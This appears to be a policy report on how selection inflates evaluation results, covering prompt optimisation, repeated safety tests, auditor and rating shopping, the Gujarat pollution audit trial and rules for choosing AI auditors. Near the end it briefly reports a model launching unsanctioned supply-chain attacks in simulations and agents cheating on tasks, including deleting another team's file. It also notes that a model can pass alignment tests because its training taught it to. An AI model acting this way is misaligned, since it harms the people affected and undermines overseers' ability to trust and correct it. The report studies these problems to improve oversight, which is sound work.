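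When new questions are unavailable, a developer can at least check whether the winner did better than luck would predict. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, did this for 36 alternative prompts meant to help a model detect toxic comments. They measured accuracy on the group of comments where the model did worst. They repeatedly resampled the test comments, subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that no prompt had a real advantage, and recorded the largest remaining gain. The best of 36 prompts would gain an average of 2.7 percentage points by luck alone, more than the 1.9 points the actual winner gained.

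This check needs the results of all 36 prompts, so someone who sees only the winning prompt's result cannot perform it. This is another reason to publish the scores of discarded variants.

### Systems that keep every measured improvement

A developer may repeat this selection many times, or let an AI system do it automatically. Some systems propose changes to their own instructions, test them and keep any that score higher. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures how far such systems overstate their progress.

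In each round of the main experiments, a language model wrote four new versions of its instructions. The program tested all four on a small set of questions and adopted the best if it beat the current version. It reused these questions in every round. The researchers also tested the instructions on 600 questions that the program never used for selection.

Most rewrites made the instructions worse. The first rewrite often improved on the one-sentence starting instruction, but after that only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites were improvements, depending on the task and model. Because so few rewrites help, the measured gains of the accepted ones are even more overstated. Suppose a rewrite lowers true accuracy by 4 points, and the error in its measured gain also has a standard deviation of 4 points. The program adopts it 16 percent of the time, and when it does, the measured gain averages about 2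 points. That overstates the true change by about 6 points, even though the program did not choose among several candidates.

Hu and Tang planned their main study in advance and repeated each set-up eight times. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' requests and solving grade-school mathematics problems. With 16 selection questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the 600 held back. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Using more selection questions also produced better instructions for sorting questions by type, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. There was no detectable improvement for mathematics.

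The study also compared rules for deciding when to adopt a change. The table shows how much real accuracy each rule gained with 16 selection questions, relative to adopting any measured improvement.

| Rule | When it adopts the best rewrite | Real accuracy compared with the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Select, then confirm | It wins on half the questions and again on the other half | 1.6 points lower (standard error 1.2) |
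| Calibrated estimate | Its gain is still positive after shrinkage toward results from earlier runs | 2.1 points lower (standard error 1.1) |
| Significance test | Its gain passes a statistical test at the 5 percent level | 7.4 and 12.3 points lower for two models sorting questions by type |

None of these rules improved on the simple one over whole runs. The first two results are averages over four settings, and the differences could be due to chance. The significance test clearly rejected too many real improvements.

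One possible reason is that reusing the questions already makes the simple rule cautious. If the current instructions have a true accuracy of 70 percent but scored 80 by luck, a rewrite with a true accuracy of 75 percent will usually score lower on the same questions unless it benefits from the same luck. The program then keeps the current instructions and misses a real improvement. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in" and found patterns consistent with it, but did not show that it caused the results.

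The confirmation step in this comparison was also weaker than fresh re-scoring. The program reused both halves of its questions in later rounds, and when a rewrite failed confirmation, it tried new candidates, each of which had another chance to pass.

GEPA, an established prompt optimizer, showed the same overstatement. With 16 selection questions, the reported gain on sorting questions by type was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On bank requests, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. On mathematics, the reported gain was 6.2 points, but the instructions were 0.9 points worse. Using more selection questions did not detectably improve GEPA's instructions, partly because testing each candidate on more questions left less time to search. A small test can therefore be good enough to choose a change but far too small to report how much the change helped.

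Hu and Tang corrected the reported gains by re-scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions, which added about a tenth to the compute for a run with 16 selection questions. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is as large as many of the gains, so measuring an improvement of a few points would take several hundred questions. The experiments changed only instructions, used models with at most 27 billion parameters, and did not include coding or agent tasks.

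### Repeating a safety test until a version passes

A lab whose model fails a safety test normally changes the model and tests it again. It should do this, but each retest also gives the lab another chance to pass by luck.

Suppose a model must refuse at least 95 of 100 dangerous requests to pass a test, and its true refusal rate is 92 percent. It has an 18 percent chance of passing. If the lab makes five versions that are no safer and tests each on a new set of 100 requests, the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent. With ten versions, it is 86 percent. If the lab reports only the final test, readers can't tell whether it fixed the model or a version passed by luck.

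If the lab plans to test at most five versions, it can raise the standard in advance. Requiring 97 refusals brings the chance that at least one of five unsafe versions passes back to 17 percent. But a version with a true refusal rate of 98 percent would then pass only 86 percent of the time, down from 98 percent.

A larger final test works better. The lab can use the 100-request test during development, choose a version, and then test that version once on 1,000 new requests. A model that refuses 92 percent of dangerous requests has less than one chance in a thousand of refusing at least 950 of them. If the chosen version fails, the lab can develop it further, but it should report the failure and use new requests for the next final test.

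Reusing the same requests causes a different problem. Chance affects the score less from one test to the next, because a model that fails a request once will often fail it again. But engineers can study the failures and train the model to refuse those requests or very similar ones. The score then rises, even though the model's behavior on other dangerous requests may not have changed.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a lab can act on a failed test. When a later version of such a model passes, outsiders need to know how many versions the lab tested, whether it changed the test or the passing score, and whether the final result came from requests not used during development. A system card, the document in which a lab describes a new model's tests, could report all of this in a few lines. It should also include the earlier scores, because a steady rise from 80 to 96 is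 better evidence that the lab fixed the model than nine scores near 92 followed by a 95.

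## Auditor shopping: how it works and what other industries measured

A developer whose model fails an audit can look for a different auditor instead of changing the model. It can do this in three ways, and a rule that stops one may have no effect on the others.

The first way is to collect several verdicts and show only the best. This is the any-approval rule again, and it inflates the result even if every auditor is honest and under no pressure. The second is to replace an auditor who seems likely to object, so that nobody writes the unfavorable verdict. In the third, auditors soften their verdicts to win or keep clients. Economists who study credit ratings call this *catering*.

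Suppose auditor A approves 10 percent of unsafe systems and auditor B approves 30 percent, and their errors are independent.

| What happens | Unsafe systems approved |
|---|---|
| The company accepts an auditor chosen at random | 20% |
| It collects both verdicts and shows the better one | 37% |
| It replaces A with B before the audit | 30% |
| It keeps A, who relaxes to B's standard | 30% |
| A relaxes, and the company also collects both verdicts | 51% |

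Collecting both verdicts lets the company benefit if either auditor happens to approve. To benefit from replacing A, the company has to know in advance who is lenient, because it chooses before it sees a verdict. Catering requires only an auditor who fears losing work. The three are connected in practice, since an auditor who sees a company dismiss a strict colleague has a reason to be less strict.

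### Honest raters and inflated ratings

Companies that issue bonds and similar investments have paid for their own credit ratings since the 1970s. After the 2008 financial crisis, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp asked why this arrangement had only recently begun to inflate ratings, and argued that it was because the investments had become more complex.

In one model of ratings shopping, each rating agency gives an unbiased estimate of what an investment is worth, and the issuer can consult several agencies and publish the most favorable rating. The agencies nearly agree about a simple investment, so the issuer gains little by asking a second agency. They disagree more about a complex investment, so the most favorable rating may be far too high.

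An example with three agencies shows how shopping can start suddenly. Suppose an investment is worth 70 on a scale of 100. Each rating costs the issuer what it would gain from two more points on its published score, and the issuer decides in advance how many ratings to buy. A second rating raises the expected best score by 0.56 standard deviations of the agencies' error, and a third by another 0.28.

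| Standard deviation of each agency's error | Ratings worth buying | Average overstatement of the published rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 | 0 |
| 5 points | 2 | 2.8 points |
| 10 points | 3 | 8.5 points |

Doubling the error from 5 to 10 points triples the overstatement, because the issuer now also finds it worthwhile to buy the third rating.

An investor who knows how many ratings the issuer bought can correct for the overstatement, as a customer could with the five reviewers, but an investor who believes the published rating is the only one will pay too much.

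AI systems probably resemble complex investments, because auditors have no agreed way to measure most of the risks. Their honest verdicts could therefore differ widely, and a developer would gain more from asking several of them.

### Shopping and catering before the financial crisis

The investments at the center of the crisis included collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools many debts and sells claims on the payments in layers called tranches. The safest tranches are paid first, and they usually received the top rating, AAA.

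Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. We would expect the opposite if agencies kept to their standards and issuers hid bad ratings, because the second agency may have refused to give a single-rated tranche AAA.

Their broad sample covered 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. Investors trusted the second rating enough to accept an interest rate about 0.05 percentage points lower on CDOs with both. Griffin and colleagues estimated that even a difference of 0.04 points was worth about $1.5 million on a typical deal, three times the usual fee for a rating, so issuers had a strong incentive to get both. Yet after the researchers adjusted for the type of debt, the year and the initial interest rate, the odds of a formal default event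 were 63% lower for CDOs with one of the two ratings than for CDOs with both.

The comparison is limited because only about 11 percent of the CDOs were rated by just one of the two agencies, and the gap came mainly from deals issued in 2006 and 2007. Earlier research on other asset-backed securities found more downgrades among those with one rating, as expected if issuers shopped for ratings, but its data ended in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades.

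A closer look at 716 CDOs gave stronger evidence of catering. On the same deal, the two agencies' assumed probabilities of default differed by 30 percent on average, and their assumed correlations between defaults by 57 percent. Such different assumptions should often have led to different ratings. Yet across the broad sample, both agencies gave AAA ratings to 96 percent, by value, of the tranches that at least one of them rated AAA.

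When Moody's and S&P's models disagreed on how much of a deal could be rated AAA, the agency with the stricter model narrowed the gap by allowing more than its model supported. If Moody's model allowed 10 percentage points more than S&P's, S&P exceeded its own model by about 7 points. In the reverse case, Moody's exceeded its own model by about 3.5 points.

The agencies later downgraded deals with large upward adjustments more severely. This suggests that the adjustments lacked a good reason, such as a skilled manager whose work the model ignored, because deals adjusted for good reasons should have held up well. Where S&P had originally considered a deal's debts riskier, it also later downgraded the deal more sharply than Moody's did, so its first assessment seems to have contained information that the rating left out.

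S&P's adjustments also followed Moody's model when S&P's own model was more generous. Catering explains this result less well, because S&P had no competitive reason to adjust in those cases. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks often designed deals around Moody's model, which would produce this pattern.

The threat of shopping gave rating agencies a reason to cater to banks. Before the rules changed, a bank could pay a small fee to break its contract with an agency and keep the rating secret. A former managing director at Moody's told the US commission investigating the crisis that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

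### What a two-rating rule changed in Europe

Since 2013, European Union rules have required issuers of these complex investments to obtain and disclose at least two ratings. Agencies must also submit their ratings to a public database. *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior* (Karimov, Kara and colleagues, 2025) compared the *spread*, the interest investors demanded above a benchmark rate, on European tranches issued before 2008 and after 2013.

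Before 2008, tranches with two or more ratings had spreads about 19 percent lower than those with one, which suggests that investors suspected issuers of hiding a second rating. After 2013, this difference was too small to detect. But tranches with three ratings had spreads about 26 percent lower than those with two, so investors may have begun to wonder about a missing third rating instead.

Arithmetic supports their suspicion. Suppose again that each agency's error has a standard deviation of 10 points. If an issuer obtains three ratings and publishes the best two, their average is 4.2 points too high, half the overstatement from publishing only the best. With five ratings, the best two average 8.3 points too high, so the two-rating rule achieves almost nothing. Requiring issuers to publish every rating prevents this selection, though it can miss preliminary opinions that never become ratings.

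The signs of catering also faded. Before 2008, investors demanded spreads about 19 percent higher when agencies agreed, as if they distrusted the agreement, but after 2013 they did not. This result is less certain, because when Karimov and colleagues matched similar tranches, they found no significant effect of agreement in either period on its own. Spreads also show only what investors suspected. The crisis itself could have changed investors' behavior, so the new rules may not explain the whole difference.

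### Companies that change auditors

A company's financial auditor gives an opinion on whether its accounts fairly represent the business. Managers have strong reasons to avoid an unfavorable opinion, which can lower the share price and make it harder to raise money. American researchers once thought that changing auditors did not help managers avoid one, because new auditors' first opinions were generally no better than the old auditors' last ones.

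That comparison omits what the old auditor would have said this year. Suppose 100 struggling companies change auditors. Last year, 40 of them received unfavorable opinions. Their businesses have since deteriorated, so the old auditors would have given 60 unfavorable opinions this year, but the new auditors give 40. A before-and-after comparison shows no change, even though switching spared 20 companies an unfavorable opinion.

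Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, avoided this mistake in a study of British companies. He included both companies that kept their auditors and companies that switched, and estimated how likely each was to receive an unfavorable opinion if it stayed and if it switched. Companies tended to choose whichever option made an unfavorable opinion less likely. When he looked only at companies that had switched, as the American studies had, the effect disappeared.

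Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that shopping motivated 17 percent of auditor dismissals. These dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than other dismissals. A company that waits has a better idea of what its current auditor will say and leaves the new auditor less time to find problems.

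Auditor shopping persisted in the United States even though companies had to report a change of auditor promptly, along with any disagreements with the auditor and any modified opinions from the previous two years. Britain did not require companies to notify the London Stock Exchange of a change. The American disclosure rules may have made shopping less common, but they could not reveal an opinion that the dismissed auditor had not yet written.

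Boards' audit committees, which are supposed to protect the integrity of the audit, did not stop auditor shopping either. Lennox estimates that these committees were more likely to disapprove of dismissals motivated by shopping, but the dismissals went ahead anyway. Independent members were more likely to leave the committees that had disapproved. Managers may have removed them, or they may have resigned in protest.

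All of these estimates depend on predicting an opinion that no auditor gave, so the 17 percent could be too high or too low if companies that switch differ from the rest in ways the model misses. But Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, used the same method on Spanish companies and also found that switching audit firms worked. Switching to a different partner within the same firm did not, though earlier research in China had found that it did. A rule that only rotates partners within an audit firm may therefore miss the more effective form of shopping, which is switching firms.

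### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on remedies comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to submit yearly pollution audits and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

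The old system already required auditors to be certified, barred audit firms from serving a plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify anyone who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, plants paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly $800. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

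To find out what the plants really emitted, the researchers had independent engineering colleges repeat the measurements. In the group under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59 percent exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the repeat measurements.

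The auditors reported 73 percent of plants as just under the particle limit, but only 19 percent of the repeat measurements fell in that range. They also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges found. Plants were therefore not choosing the best of several honest readings, which would have produced many very low ones. The auditors appear to have invented numbers that would satisfy the regulator without attracting attention.

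The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
3. The engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' plant readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These were the *back-checks*.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from about $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

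False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed group, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Six months after the last audits, the plants' emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The reduction probably depended on the regulator's willingness to act on the reports. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

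Some false reporting remained. In the reformed group, auditors reported 39 percent of plants as just under the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

Every plant in the reformed group received the whole package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and an auditor could pocket the higher fee without doing the work. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract clients. Random assignment would also achieve little if the fee did not cover an honest audit.

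### Matching the remedy to the problem

| Remedy | Collecting several verdicts | Replacing a strict auditor | Softened verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing every verdict | Lets readers correct for the selection | Reveals the change, but not the verdict it prevented | Little effect if every verdict is lenient |
| Random assignment | Prevents it, if only the assigned auditor's verdict counts | Prevents it | Removes the reward for a lenient reputation, but not bribes |
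| Central payment | No direct effect | No direct effect | Ends the auditor's dependence on the client's fee |
| Back-checks | Expose some lucky verdicts | Make lenient auditors easier to identify | Make leniency risky |

Publishing every verdict is the cheapest remedy and works well against shopping among honest auditors. Some rules instead forbid companies to apply to several assessors at once, as the European Union's do for certain AI systems. Neither approach would have helped much in Gujarat, where a plant needed only one auditor to obtain a false report.

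Random assignment has to be binding from the start. If a developer can see a draft report, withdraw and ask for another random auditor, it can keep going until one approves.

A back-check needs a reliable second measurement, which is easier to get for smoke emissions than for AI safety. If the back-checker uses the same flawed tests as the auditor, paying auditors to agree with the back-check would reward shared errors and penalize an auditor who noticed a problem the others missed. A better test would use planted flaws that the organizer knows about and the auditor does not.

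### What the remedies cost

Random assignment and a fixed fee remove most of the competition between auditors. Firms can't win clients by working faster or developing a better test, so they have less reason to improve. But competition is useful only if customers want accuracy. In Gujarat, competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one, and Griffin and colleagues warn that more competition between rating agencies may lower the quality of ratings. Paying auditors for accuracy, as the Gujarat trial did in its second year, encourages them to compete on that instead.

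The loss of expertise under random assignment is a more serious concern for AI. A developer that chooses its own auditor can pick a specialist in biological risk, while a random draw might send someone who has never tested for it. Suppose three of ten auditors are specialists who miss a dangerous flaw 10 percent of the time, and the other seven miss it 40 percent of the time. A random auditor would miss it 31 percent of the time. If the specialists' errors were independent, a developer that shopped between two of them and used the more favorable verdict would get the flaw through 19 percent of the time, less often than under the random assignment meant to prevent shopping.

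The solution is to draw at random only among qualified auditors. This was done in the Gujarat trial, where all the auditors were certified and their teams had to include several kinds of engineers and scientists. For some AI risks, though, there may be only two or three qualified groups in the world, and some of them may already work for the developer.

Central payment also needs a source of money and someone to administer it. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money and ran the assignments. A permanent system would probably charge the companies and be run by a public body. That body's mistakes in deciding which auditors are qualified would affect every audit.

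Seeking a second opinion can also be legitimate, because it can correct an honest auditor's mistaken refusal. Forbidding a second audit would leave the developer with only an appeal against refusals, which, like shopping, is biased toward approval.

A better rule would allow a second opinion but keep the first one public. Suppose half of all systems are bad and each auditor is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the other. If the developer can ask only one auditor, an approved system has a 90 percent chance of being good. That chance falls to 84 percent if the developer would have hidden a refusal and asked a second auditor. When both verdicts are public and the auditors disagree, the chance is 50 percent, the same as before either audit. The second opinion thus cancels a mistaken refusal without turning it into an approval, and a third auditor, again chosen at random, could settle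 the question.

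## Rules for choosing who audits an AI system

If a developer may seek a second opinion but not hide the first, somebody has to keep track of refusals. The European Union's AI Act has a rule of this kind, but only for some systems.

### The European route through a notified body

The EU AI Act lists certain uses of AI as high-risk. Before selling a system for one of these uses, a company (the "provider") must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, such as screening job applicants, the provider checks its own system.

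The main exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards, it must go to a *notified body*, an assessor that a national government has designated. If the buyer is a police or immigration authority, a public regulator takes the notified body's place, and the provider has no choice of assessor. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the product's own approval procedure. General-purpose models, including the most capable ones, don't need a notified body's approval.

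These rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late. The European Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometrics, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. There is therefore still little experience with the procedure.

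Under *Annex VII*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, the provider makes two applications, one about how it designs and tests its systems and one about the system itself. The notified body can demand more tests or run its own. If everything else proves insufficient, it can examine the trained model. After approval, it audits the provider periodically.

The provider may apply to a notified body "of their choice", but with each application it must declare in writing that it has not submitted "the same application" to another notified body.

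### What a refused provider can do next

The declaration clearly forbids parallel applications, so a provider cannot apply to three notified bodies at once and use any approval it gets. It also seems to forbid taking an identical application to another body after a refusal, because the provider would have to declare that no other body had received it.

The word "same" causes difficulty because the annex does not define it. A provider that rewrites its documentation, retrains the model or narrows the system's intended purpose could argue that its application is new. Sometimes it should submit a new application, such as when the refusal was about training data. Annex VII then requires the provider to retrain the system before applying again, but doesn't require it to return to the body that refused.

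Once a system is approved, the notified body that issued the certificate must assess any later change that could affect compliance. A provider that was refused a certificate, however, can apparently change its system and take it to a different notified body.

Article 45 of the Act makes such a move harder to hide. A notified body must report refusals to the national authority that supervises it and to the other notified bodies. It must also tell bodies that assess the same types of system about the problems behind negative results. The information is confidential, so customers may never learn of a refusal. The article also doesn't specify how much weight the second body should give the first one's decision.

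A provider that expects a refusal might also withdraw its application before the decision. *Article 45* covers refused approvals but does not mention withdrawn applications. The EU's rules for medical devices, by contrast, require notified bodies to tell one another about manufacturers that withdraw before a decision, and require manufacturers to disclose earlier refusals when they apply again.

The second body's response to learning of a refusal makes a large difference. Suppose each body approves a system if it estimates the system's value to be above zero, the bodies' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and every refused provider applies to a second body.

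| Procedure | Harmful system (−1) passes | Beneficial system (+1) passes |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 16% | 84% |
| A second body ignores the refusal | 29% | 97% |
| A second body requires an estimate above 1 after a refusal | 18% | 92% |

In the last row, the second body corrects half of the mistaken refusals and raises the rate of wrong approvals by only two percentage points. If assessors share refusals with each other, a second application can therefore be a fairly safe form of appeal, even if the refusals aren't public. But this requires the second body to be stricter when it knows about a refusal, and it has a reason not to be stricter if it wants the provider's business.

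### Evaluators whom a lab invites

Outside assessment of the most capable models is still largely voluntary. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, labs usually grant assessors access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

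Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) discloses some of the company's terms. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, own no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. It named METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as the evaluators it was working with, and said it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

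METR has the closest access. Six of its employees work in Anthropic's offices and can see much of what an Anthropic employee can. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish. But the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

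A ban on financial dependence solves only part of the problem, because even an evaluator that takes no fee needs the company's permission to come back. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants.

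Gyges wrote this in September 2026, a month before Anthropic announced the terms. The ban on vetoing conclusions addresses part of the complaint, but Anthropic still decides whether METR stays.

### Criticism from an evaluator that agreed

If METR were softening its verdicts to keep its access, its published reviews should be mild. They are not.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. It published the original and updated versions of its review and explained the differences. Anthropic later engaged METR again.

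The next review was harsher in some respects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the possibility that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

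The reviewers had started work under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication of this review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic did neither. After hearing Anthropic's feedback, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes and did not alter any conclusions. The review was fairly light, however, and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

In November METR published a deeper investigation under terms that let it say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

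METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

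The October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, appeared without redactions, while one of the November publications lost most of its best evidence to redactions. METR had seen far more confidential material by November, which helps explain the difference. Readers have to trust METR's judgment where they cannot see the evidence, but the right to disclose redactions lets them know where that is.

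Recording only whether METR agreed that the risk was low would count both the October and November reviews as approvals and leave out the reasons for them. Those reasons matter because an approval based on a model's limited abilities may no longer hold for the next model, whereas one based on strong safeguards might still hold. The reviews also appeared three months or more after the date they covered, too late to serve as votes on whether to release the July models.

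Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside groups can yet "audit" the risk that AI systems might try to undermine human control. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring this risk, and companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A model may do well on an alignment test simply because its training taught it to pass such tests. These limits make a lab's choice of evaluator matter more.

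One way to limit that choice is to have the same evaluator examine several labs. In the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. No company could gain by finding a more lenient evaluator for that study. But participation was voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could have stayed out.

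### Proposed standards and licenses

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a more formal system with four levels of assurance. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading labs. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

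Labeling audit levels matters because a company can shop for an easier audit as well as a more lenient auditor. If a lab expects to fail a second-level audit, it might commission a first-level one from the same auditor and advertise that it passed, without either party acting dishonestly. A customer could spot the substitution only if the report stated the level and the customer knew which level to expect.

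The proposal also recommends standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with labs, and staff would have to wait before moving between labs and audit firms. The proposal calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but should not have undue influence over its conclusions. Outsiders might see only a summary or redacted version, while the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report.

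A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would enforce the standards. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. People who know the field well support the proposal, but many of them have a stake in it, since several work for organizations that evaluate or audit AI, including METR.

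Some American proposals would have governments license private verifiers. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would have the state attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would help a developer defend itself against some lawsuits. If the state designated several organizations, a developer could choose among them.

Licensing auditors sets a minimum standard, but it does not by itself stop developers from shopping among them for an approval. Suppose an unlicensed auditor wrongly approves 30 percent of unsafe systems, and licensing cuts this to 10 percent. If a developer can hide refusals and apply to four licensed auditors whose errors are independent, at least one will approve 34 percent of unsafe systems, which is worse than using a single unlicensed auditor. The gain from licensing disappears unless the rules limit the number of applications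 or make each auditor report its refusals to the next. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 also leave room for this kind of shopping.

### Assessors whom the developer does not choose

A government can avoid the problem by sending its own staff. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would place teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would focus strictly on national security, with full access to facilities and models, and would check whether the safeguards matched each model's risk. Federal agencies would first have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The proposal compares this arrangement to the supervision of large banks and nuclear power plants.

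A public assessor has no clients to lose, and a law can give it access that a company cannot withdraw. If it examines every lab, it can also compare them using confidential evidence that a private evaluator might not be allowed to combine. But with a single assessor, a flaw in its tests affects every company at once, and nobody else may be able to notice it. Governments also have their own interests, including faster development of AI for military use. Examiners who work inside a company for years may come to share its outlook.

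Public assessors can already publish unwelcome results. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity exercises before its public release. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets it had no permission to attack, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The testers had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, so the result shows what the model would attempt, not how often an attack would get past them in normal use. Testing an unreleased model without its filters normally requires the developer's cooperation, which the developer can refuse unless the law requires it.

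Once a model is public, a tester may not need the developer's help. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests in December 2026. According to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's researchers write the tests, run them on each new release and publish every result. They keep the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

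*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios, and the testers repeat each variant five times. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

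Google could not choose a more lenient tester for that comparison or withhold the 62.8 percent result. METR's reviews cannot provide this kind of comparison across dozens of models, but METR could partly judge from confidential documents how well a company monitors the agents it uses internally. Gray Swan's cheating test cannot measure that monitoring, so a lab that does well on the tracker could still have weak internal controls.

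A company can also choose which published results to advertise. If 20 equally safe models took 17 unrelated tests, each would have a 58 percent chance of ranking first on at least one, and its developer could advertise that result alone. Readers can check the other scores, but not every model has taken every test. In early December, the tracker listed 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Across all models, 54 had taken the chemical weapons test and only 20 the cheating test.

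Gray Swan also relies on its own judgment, since it designs the tests and decides what counts as cheating. A change log entry from December 2 lists results for a model labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company appears to test at least one of its own products alongside other companies' models. The tracker has an independence policy and invites people to report errors, but a second group running its own version of the tests would be a stronger check.

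### Which rule each arrangement produces

The table describes the arrangements as they operate or as their supporters propose them.

| Arrangement | Who picks the assessor? | Can a developer apply to several at once? | Who learns of an unfavorable verdict? | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified body | Provider, except for some public buyers | No, for the same application | Supervising authority and other notified bodies | One approval is enough, and a changed application may get another chance |
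| Evaluator invited by a lab | Lab | Yes | The public, if the terms allow publication | The lab decides, and reviews are advice |
| Licensed private verifiers | Developer, from an approved list | Yes, unless the license rules forbid it | Depends on the license rules | Any-approval, if refusals stay hidden |
| Embedded federal examiners (proposed) | Government | No | Government | One public assessor judges the safeguards |
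| Public tracker | Tester | Not applicable | Everyone | No approval, and readers compare scores |

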